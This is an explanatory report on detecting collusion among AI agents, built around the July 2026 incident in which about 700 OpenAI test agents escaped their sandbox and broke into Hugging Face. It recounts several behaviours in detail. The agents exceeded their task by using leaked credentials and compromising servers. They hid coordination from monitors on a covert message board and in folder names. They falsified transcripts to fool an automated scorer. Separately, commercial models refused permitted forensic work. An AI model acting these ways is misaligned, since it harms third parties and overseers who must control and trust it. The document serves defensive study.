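|---|---|---|
| Message frequency | Two agents exchange far more messages than their tasks require | They share a difficult task |
| Response timing | One agent repeatedly acts just after another, or with unusually regular delays | Both respond to the same event |
| Unequal contribution | Some agents take the easy or profitable work and leave the rest to others | They have different skills or permissions |
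| Unusual agreement | Two agents almost never disagree | They run on the same model or read the same evidence |

Raw agreement is especially easy to misread. If two reviewers work independently and each approves 90% of orders, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of orders. An agreement rate of 85% is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and even 100% might only mean that they apply the same rule.

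*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes combining several such signals when the agents belong to different companies. Suppliers' agents might rig an auction through the wording or timing of their bids, without explicit messages. The detector would estimate how much an agent's bids reveal about who will win, a quantity called mutual information, which is zero if the two are independent. It would also examine timing and tool calls, and set its alarm threshold using runs known to be free of collusion. The published results are placeholders, so this is only a design so far.

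Monitors that only read the agents' conversation may miss collusion. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents identified potential partners through hints in public discussion, and monitors with the full conversation missed many of these exchanges. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) had agents secretly signal card counts in blackjack. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion from another task, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. Detectors that combined activation readings from all the agents did much better, and the best method for each of four models reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00.

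### Separating collusion from innocent coordination

If every colluder in a test has a private channel and no honest agent does, a detector can achieve a high AUC by recognizing private conversations. Besides their refusers and honest coordinators, Mohsin and Rahman therefore included agents that openly favored the colluders' option and groups that faced public pressure to choose it because of cost.

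On these tests, a probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method barely separated colluders from honest coordinators, with an AUC of 0.60. Its AUC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that used only message length, speaking order, message count and group size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUC of 0.88, so even a good score on that comparison is weak evidence that a probe detects collusion.

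Detection performance also depends on when it is measured. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when the company would want the alert. Text monitors also had little evidence before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the option in public.

In the fairest test, agents received the same briefing and chose whether to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to distinguish the agents that colluded from those that refused, and included honest coordinators in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. Its worst false alarms still came from honest coordinators, apparently because it had partly learned to detect private agreement.

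A company could borrow this approach by letting pairs of buyers use a private channel for a harmless purpose, such as dividing the day's orders, and using those conversations to set the detector's threshold. They would be a much more useful baseline than buyers that never talk to each other.

### Harm without an agreement

These detectors may have no misconduct to find when every action is acceptable. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers that drifted toward high prices without an explicit way to coordinate. In another simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time, and some repeatedly took it while others' jobs waited or became unaffordable. Telling the agents to behave fairly was often not enough when the environment still rewarded the harmful strategy.

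Huang and colleagues measured these problems from outside the agents, using indicators defined in advance. In the purchasing example, the equivalent indicator would be a running total of all ten buyers' orders. A check on the total would stop the overspending without establishing that any buyer did something wrong. The company would still have to decide which orders to cancel.

Attackers can make a harmful job harder to detect by dividing it among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that each part can look harmless in its own transcript, but monitoring across accounts can reveal the whole job.

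### Remedies and their objections

A fixed baseline from clean runs solves the median problem. If the company recorded a normal score of 1 before the trouble began, it can still flag six deviants out of ten, or all ten. But fixed baselines fail when the work changes, as AcMAS did when it flagged every honest agent on a new kind of task. Runs without an attacker also aren't necessarily clean. In Vaid's results, a third of agents cheated in their first round as a team. The company therefore needs to check the agents' work before recording a run as normal, or its baseline may include cheating.

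Vaid recommends checking outcomes by accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Hu and colleagues added a second, stricter evaluator, and counted a submission as a confirmed cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary evaluator and failed the strict one. But the strict evaluator used the same test inputs, so programs with memorized answers could still pass. Separate AI reviewers also reduced the number of cheats that got through, but they sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Many tasks have no decisive test. For example, it is harder for a company to check whether a buyer chose the best supplier than whether forty chairs arrived.

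An outcome check also has to run before other agents see the work. Many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected, so removing rejected work from the shared record may help, though Vaid has not tested this. Warnings from honest agents also worked best early. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. However, a compromised agent could issue false warnings to block legitimate work. A reputation system could give more weight to reliable agents, but if it measured reliability by agreement with the majority, it would discount honest agents when most others were cheating, which is when their warnings matter most.

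Timing and dependency analysis is used to find agents whose actions are more correlated than chance would predict. One method is to shuffle the agents' names across the log many times and compare the real log with the shuffled ones. However, a Friday deadline can make ten buying agents act at the same time without any collusion, and mistakes in the analysis can produce false correlations.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, ran into this second problem with logs from a German wiki that thousands of agents used to exchange messages in 2026. The analysis counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours. It initially gave a *p*-value of about 0.0005, so such a result would be very unlikely by chance. But the code had discarded pairs by the same agent before shuffling the names. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted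 as coordination in the real log, and shuffling could only lower the number.

With the error fixed, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled logs. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row. But the timing test had missed coordination that a person could find by reading the pages. Murtuza identified 4,320 revisions, almost a third of the total, as messages between agents.

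## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: warning signs and late detection

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated it on a message board they had built inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's staff had noticed an earlier version of the board in May and again in June, but did not connect the agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after it ended.

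The main source for what the staff knew is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Two OpenAI researchers had described the events three weeks earlier at the Black Hat security conference, and Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from their talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also sent investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so they did not test its account of why staff acted or failed to act.

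### A message board inside a software repository

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could still download software packages from a shared repository called Artifactory. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. While looking for a workaround, it discovered that it could write files to the repository. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.

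The agents could post notes using a shared password that OpenAI had given them for the repository, so an access log would have shown the posts as authorized activity. In the following weeks, agents in training and testing also found an unintended route to the internet.

The board grew much larger in July, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 participants, who sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to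 risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest.

The two August reports explain the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents could produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference matters for detection because a monitor that looked only for stolen answers could miss agents falsifying the record of how they got them.

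Wijk and colleagues also found that agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, which supports calling it uninstructed misbehaviour. However, Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt. Outsiders therefore can't check how clearly the instructions set limits.

More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack after it began, so a detector that compares each agent with its peers would have flagged the few that did not join.

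### Signals and responses

| Date | What was visible | Who saw it | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Notes between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team, around May 26 | No response reported | No reason given |
| June 27 | A port sweep (a scan for services that accept connections), which led staff to the message board | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Let the test continue | Staff judged that they did not need to stop it |
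| July 4–6 | A repository outage and an unauthorized administrator account | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Rebuilt the repository, revoked passwords and fixed the known flaw | Treated as an incident, but as a compromise of the repository |
| July 8–13 | A new board, internet access and, from July 9, the activity that led to the intrusion | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | Nothing | Monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover all research runs |
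| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a break-in | OpenAI staff | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | No known link to its own agents |
| July 19 | Unusual requests to an internal identity system | A monitoring tool, then responders | Began stopping the tests | Treated as an incident inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Incident responders | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely | Both companies had found the same stolen credentials |

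The June 27 alert is the clearest missed opportunity. The monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff who investigated its alert correctly concluded that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began, but the staff let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this decision. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's reasoning. Scanning a network may have looked normal in a test that asks agents to hack software.

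OpenAI's report says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, but this information apparently did not reach those leaders.

This may explain why the July repair was incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board by July 6 and believed it had fixed the problem. The messages may simply have disappeared when responders replaced the old repository. The new repository came online early on July 6, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later. Sixteen hours after that, they had a new board. This time they wrote their messages in folder names, so a search for suspicious files could have missed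 them.

Rebuilding the repository also could not change the model. The July attack was mainly the work of an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had not intended to release. According to OpenAI, its agents had trained while the first board and the internet route were available. The company later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. Replacing a compromised server is a standard repair after an outsider breaks in, but here the source of the trouble was the model, which OpenAI kept running.

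### How the two investigations became one

The alert that finally set off OpenAI's response came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not from their attack on Hugging Face. The activity on OpenAI's systems produced the unusual identity requests on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of the machine running the repository.

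Agents running on a different experimental model also regained administrator access that day, using key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the repository anyone could read. The material remained usable after those earlier agents stopped, like a false account number in the purchasing team's shared memory.

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also searched an outside account where the agents had stored files and found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's repository. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

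Until that exchange, Hugging Face did not know whose autonomous system had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped but not where they had gone. On July 17, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face only whether its own data was safe. If it had also searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, it might have found the link three days sooner.

### Disputes about the delay

Accounts of the delay differ partly because they start counting from different events. The recognition on July 20 came 55 days after May 26, around when an internal team saw agents using the board. It came 23 days after the June 27 alert and nine days after agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation.

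Reuters reported the delay in July, before OpenAI had published its timeline. According to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), Reuters's sources said OpenAI did not notice the break-in until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI. Some also described earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent explained how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were connected to the July attack.

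An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to identify them. OpenAI's August report confirms the main point, since its dates show that the company recognized its role a week after the intrusion ended. The report also confirms that agents had been leaving one another notes. The accounts conflict on one detail, the date the two companies first communicated. Reuters's sources said this happened around July 20, but OpenAI reports contacting Hugging Face as a customer on July 17. OpenAI's report does not mention disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, so that claim still rests on a single unnamed source.

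It is also disputable which early events belong to the incident. On May 13, an agent searching for a missing file tried to get it from Hugging Face with another user's access token (a kind of password), which had leaked onto the internet. On May 26, other agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI says that the May 26 activity happened in an unrelated research run and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July incident. Even if the May 26 activity did not lead to the July incident, it was a warning, because agents had used strangers' credentials at Hugging Face about two months before the attack, and a similar step made the July intrusion possible. Wijk and colleagues did not examine events from May.

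### Could OpenAI have responded earlier?

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It doesn't specify which signals, or whether an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion. The timeline supports the concession, but some of the signals were much better opportunities to respond than others.

The May signal was the most useful warning. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on June 11, about 16 days after the internal team saw agents using the board. If the company had closed the board and the internet route by then, that model would have trained without access to either. It might still have learned to look for other shortcuts, since OpenAI found the same tendency in tasks unrelated to the repository. In one, an agent took control of its machine to change the time shown on a social media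 post.

Stopping the test on June 27 would probably have prevented the outage a week later, because the agents in that test went on to run their own programs inside the repository. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would also have had to delay the next round of tests, because the July attack came from new runs that exploited a different flaw. It had another opportunity to intervene on July 7, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests after two days of repairs.

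The staff's best defense is that they were handling a great deal of data, but volume alone can't explain the June decision, because they had already picked out this alert and investigated it. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, and that employees struggle to monitor them all in real time. The base-rate problem also applies, because many alerts from a hacking test will be harmless. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts the staff received in June, a figure needed to judge the decision fairly.

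### Would the production safeguards have flagged the conduct?

OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' conduct as unsafe. The test ran without them because it was meant to measure what the models could do unrestrained. The claim covers three safeguards, and the evidence differs for each.

According to OpenAI's evaluation, classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs. This is believable, but it is weak evidence that they would detect an escape. ExploitGym requires agents to write working attacks, so a classifier that flags attacks would probably also flag an agent doing the assigned task, and turning it on would have blocked much of the test.

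In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task "can drop" by a factor of more than 100 with the production setup, which includes standard instructions and the software around the model. This result concerns prevention and does not show that anyone would have received an alert. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. The attack might have failed with so few agents to share discoveries, although a single agent found the leaked credentials that started it.

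The most relevant safeguard is "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. OpenAI applied it to a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is direct evidence from the actual attack, but OpenAI does not report how many records it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. Flagging most dangerous actions may also not be enough when hundreds of agents keep trying and share whatever works.

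A reviewer also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to make one command look like another, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, with little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

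OpenAI also says that the monitoring it introduced after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already improved its searches for the behavior seen in the incident when it made this claim, so detecting this incident is a weak test of whether the system would catch a new one. An alert also would not prevent a breach if the people who received it let the test continue.

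### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules address that last problem. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 test should have stopped, because the staff had confirmed that the alert was real. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the work it covers. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks while it extended the monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes.

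OpenAI has since moved its training and testing into offline environments. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These results suggest that OpenAI can't rely on isolation alone.

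The latest changes make it faster to stop a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. On July 19, responders began stopping the tests more than five hours after the alert. The 35 seconds do not include the time to investigate an alert and decide to give the order.

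OpenAI also changed how it classifies and reports such events. In its August report, the company acknowledges that misbehavior by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises clearer rules on which teams must take part and who may halt a run. It disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models used the same kind of internal repository to exchange requests and answers between separate training tasks. In another, models uploaded files to public websites in October and again in January without asking the user. Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported in August.

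Any OpenAI employee can now report a suspected case and can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies, as this one did, will take longer.

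## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: detection, investigation and repair

Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on July 13, a week before OpenAI recognized its own role. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16 and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The IT company noze summarizes the timeline in detail in its blog post *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

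The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing software reveal files and run the agents' code. They then collected passwords and keys, which they used to move through several server clusters.

### What raised the alarm

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, including monitors of running programs and a SIEM, which gathers security logs from many sources in one place. According to noze, the alerts were not rated severe enough, and nobody combined them while the attack was running. Hugging Face credits the discovery to a language model that sorts through its security data, and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

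These accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. Hugging Face must have recognized the attack before the agents stopped on their own, because it cut them off while they were still active. But the agents were already copying data out and cleaning up that day.

An attack can produce several alerts without any of them reaching a person. Suppose a company pages its on-call engineer only for alerts with a severity of at least 8 out of 10. Within an hour, a data-processing program starts a command shell, reads a file of passwords, checks what its account is allowed to do, and connects to a file-sharing site. Each event triggers an alert with a severity of 3, so the engineer isn't paged. A system that adds up the severities of each account's alerts would reach 12 and page the engineer.

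Simple addition would also cause false alarms, since a software update might produce all four events. A language model can look for such explanations. Deciding which alerts belong together is harder. The agents at Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so a system that grouped alerts by source machine could have treated one attack as hundreds of small ones.

Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time between the first alert and a responder seeing it, but other dates set some limits. The agents gained full control of a server at 19:53 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Their last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their access. They therefore had that level of control for up to 42 hours, mostly over a weekend.

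An earlier response could have made a large difference. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to go from their first foothold to full control of a server. A responder paged in the first few minutes would have had most of that time to stop them.

### Five days and 17,613 actions

In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face reconstructed what they did from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox. This was fortunate, because a more careful intruder might leave no such record.

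The interactive replay that accompanies the timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts 17,613 recovered actions. The daily figures are:

| Date | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | 21% | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a channel for commands |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
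| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | 44% | Taking over servers and reaching the internal network |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials and gaining access to source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face could not have observed much of the activity on the first two days because it took place largely outside the company's systems. The number of actions is a poor guide to how serious they were. Monday had the fewest actions, partly because the attack ended that afternoon, but those actions included copying data. A detector that only counted events would have treated Monday much like Friday.

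Most of the actions failed. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, explained that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. The investigators therefore had to find the few attempts that worked and determine how each led to the next.

### Turning attempts into a sequence

Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, and the replay divides the attack into nine phases. The example below, also made up, shows how grouping can make 100 actions readable.

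| Actions | Result | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 logins to a database with guessed passwords | All refused | Failed password guessing |
| 24 requests to open storage folders | All refused | Failed folder search |
| 1 request to open another folder | Opened, and contained a key | Successful folder search |
| 12 repeats of that request | Opened each time | Repeats |
| 3 logins to a second server with the key | All accepted | Use of the stolen key |

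An investigator can now read five lines instead of 100. Because the key links the third line to the fifth, the investigator can see that the intruder found an open folder, took the key from it and used it on another server. The other 96 actions did not get the intruder any further.

The grouping has to take results into account. If the investigator put all 25 different folder requests into one group labeled "mostly refused", the summary would omit the request that exposed the key.

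Even with its actions grouped, the Hugging Face record would have been too long to review manually. At one minute each, the 17,613 actions would take about 294 hours to read, and the 6,280 groups about 105. Hugging Face used language-model agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of days.

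Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and scrambled data before sending it through public websites. A plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that investigators eventually found. They found the rest after working out the scrambling method and reproducing its key. If the company had replaced only the credentials from the plain search, about three-quarters of the known stolen secrets could have remained in use.

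### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face said they "refused a large part of that work". The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out.

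The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The team used the model to decode the scrambled data and build a tool for examining the agents' actions. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside provider.

The obvious way to prepare is to have a model that will do the work ready before an incident begins. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to self-hosting such a model, on Hugging Face's site. Rob T. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group. In an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, he argues that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

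A useful test would give the model logs from an old attack, including scrambled data and some harmless activity, and compare its findings with what investigators already know. This would show whether the model refuses to analyze the logs, invents events or misses them. Hugging Face gives no error rate for its AI-assisted reconstruction. The model also has to read text that the intruders wrote, so it is exposed to planted instructions, like any language-model overseer.

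Hugging Face had unusual advantages here, since hosting AI models is its business. A small company may not have the hardware or staff to run a large model. It could arrange access through a security firm before an incident, but it would have to decide whether that firm may see its credentials and customer data.

Without the models, an investigation would be slower but still possible. In SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Lee estimates that AI help cut the time needed to rebuild timelines from three or four days to about one, using techniques that investigators have taught for 20 years.

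### Repair, step by step

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in. Its disclosure lists the other repairs without dates, so they are ordered below by how they depend on one another.

**Credentials.** Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing credentials before rebuilding matters because an intruder with a working password can log in to a new server. The agents had also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which are temporary passes that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Because the agents could make new tokens with that key, Hugging Face needed to replace it, as canceling the stolen tokens would not have been enough.

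One stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several server clusters because somebody had set up a shared account incorrectly. Issuing a new password for that account would not correct the mistake, so the company would also have to remove the excess rights.

**Persistent access.** The agents had installed programs that restarted themselves and had connected a compromised server to Hugging Face's private network. The company reports that it removed the intruders' foothold from all affected clusters. Cleaning one server at a time is risky because a program still running on another server may reinfect the cleaned one.

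noze and Intelliway both report that the agents ran these self-restarting programs on eleven servers, which is not a count of every machine they touched. A figure of 181 also appears in accounts of the incident, but it is not a reliable count of servers, because noze describes it as the number of devices the agents reached on the private network and Intelliway as the number of connections the agents themselves registered.

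In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face says only that it rebuilt the compromised servers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports more specifically that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Lee and Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* both repeat this claim, but they rely on the post-mortem, so they don't confirm it independently. The claim is credible because Hugging Face's response team contributed to the post-mortem, but it is unclear whether "a third" refers to servers, clusters or some other measure.

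The third also includes systems that were not known to be compromised. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the servers, and responders could not reliably tell it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Red Sky Alliance reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. This probably took less work than examining every file, and rebuilding a clean system by mistake was much less dangerous than leaving a rootkit in place.

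The CSA lists "immutable infrastructure" among the measures that worked. This means replacing servers with new ones built from a standard image instead of modifying them while they run. This practice makes a large rebuild practical, provided the image is clean and the intruder could not alter it.

**Public content.** Hugging Face also had to establish whether the agents had changed anything that its users download. The evidence varies by type of content:

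| Content | Evidence that it was unaltered |
|---|---|
| Published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software) | Their hashes match the expected values |
| The company's source code | A review found no unauthorized changes, branches or workflow edits |
| The database behind the dataset service | The agents read it but never wrote to it |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (apps that users host on the site) | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |

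The matching hashes are the strongest evidence, provided the company stored the expected values where the agents could not reach them. The source-code review also matters because a package built from altered code would still match its own hash.

The agents had permission to change source code, and noze reports that they opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A pull request normally needs a branch to hold the new code, and noze doesn't explain how this fits with the finding that there were no unauthorized branches.

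The finding of "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets is weaker, because neither the disclosure nor noze's summary describes a check as specific as comparing hashes. The other checks make it more convincing. It applies only to content that already existed, because the agents had created their own public datasets to pass hidden data.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets with solutions to hacking tests, and found no access to other customer content. Network records also ruled out bulk copying of the dataset service's database. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but noze notes that no independent forensic report had confirmed the company's conclusions when the timeline appeared.

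Hugging Face tightened its admission controls, the rules a server cluster applies before it starts a new program, but it does not list the new rules. One useful rule would refuse any program that asks for control of the machine it runs on, unless the program is on a short approved list. The agents had gained full control of a server by using a program that asked for this kind of control. Hugging Face also blocked programs in its clusters from reaching the cloud service that hands out machine credentials.

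Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses the weekend delay only if the system rates the signal as high-severity. The company says it also improved detection, but it gives no test results for either change.

### Which ordinary sensors would respond

Although AI agents carried out the intrusion, much of it left traces that conventional tools already look for. Elastic, which sells detection software, matched the stages of the attack with rules in its products. Its analysis covers four main sources of evidence, and each kind of activity can also have an innocent cause:

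| Source | Suspicious activity | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Host sensor | A data-processing program starts a shell or collects passwords | A maintenance script |
| Server cluster's audit log | An account reads many secrets, requests identity tokens or starts a program with control of its host | Backup or deployment software |
| Cloud provider's audit log | A key works from an address that has never used it | A new automated job |
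| Network sensor | A program encodes data, then contacts an unfamiliar site | A developer sharing a file |

Together, these sources cover more than any one of them could. For example, a host sensor might miss the theft of a key if the data-processing program reveals a file without starting a shell, but the cloud log could still record the key's first use from a new address.

Network sensors would have had difficulty detecting the agents' command channel because it ran through ordinary public services. A check against known malicious addresses would have found nothing. Elastic recommends looking for destinations that are unusual for the program making the connection. For example, a data-processing server rarely needs to contact a text-sharing site, even a reputable one.

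Elastic also advises companies not to exempt approved AI tools from these rules. If a company exempts everything its coding assistant does, an intruder who takes over the assistant gets the same exemption. The company can instead allow the assistant's routine actions, such as installing packages, and keep the alerts for reading credentials and contacting unusual sites.

Elastic replayed the intrusion through its software using public information and mock data, and showed that the software can assemble the resulting alerts into an attack sequence. The exercise provides no false positive rate, and Elastic doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried. Hugging Face's experience is a reason for caution, because its sensors also produced alerts and the response still came late.

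Lee suggests adding decoys, such as fake passwords and servers that no employee has a reason to use. A decoy can give a clearer signal than an unusual login because almost nobody should touch it for a harmless reason. Decoys are well suited to catching agents that try every credential they find. A company running its own agents would have to keep the decoys away from their normal work, or one might trigger a decoy while looking for a missing file.

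### What was new besides speed and volume

Joshua Wright, a security instructor on the SANS panel, found no new methods in the attack and judged that the agents fell well short of the best human intruders. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in a commentary on the timeline, Hugging Face emphasizes how easily agents can try approaches and replace the ones that fail.

Lee describes the intrusion as the first publicly documented attack to run without human direction. Computer worms have spread unattended for decades, but they mostly follow the steps their authors wrote, whereas these agents chose new routes when earlier ones failed. The defenders therefore could not rely on an operator sleeping or losing interest.

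Rich Mogull of the CSA considers swarming, in which many agents attack at once, the only new behavior. Hugging Face had difficulty recognizing it. Its timeline describes a single autonomous agent, while InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated, based on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' message board. With only their actions as evidence, it could easily have mistaken two agents doing the same job for one agent repeating itself.

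The motive was also unusual for an intrusion, and the agents' searches referred to their hacking test. A responder who expected ransom demands or the theft of customer records might have dismissed those references. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive cloud command the agents sent was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. This limited the damage, but responders could not have counted on it during the attack.

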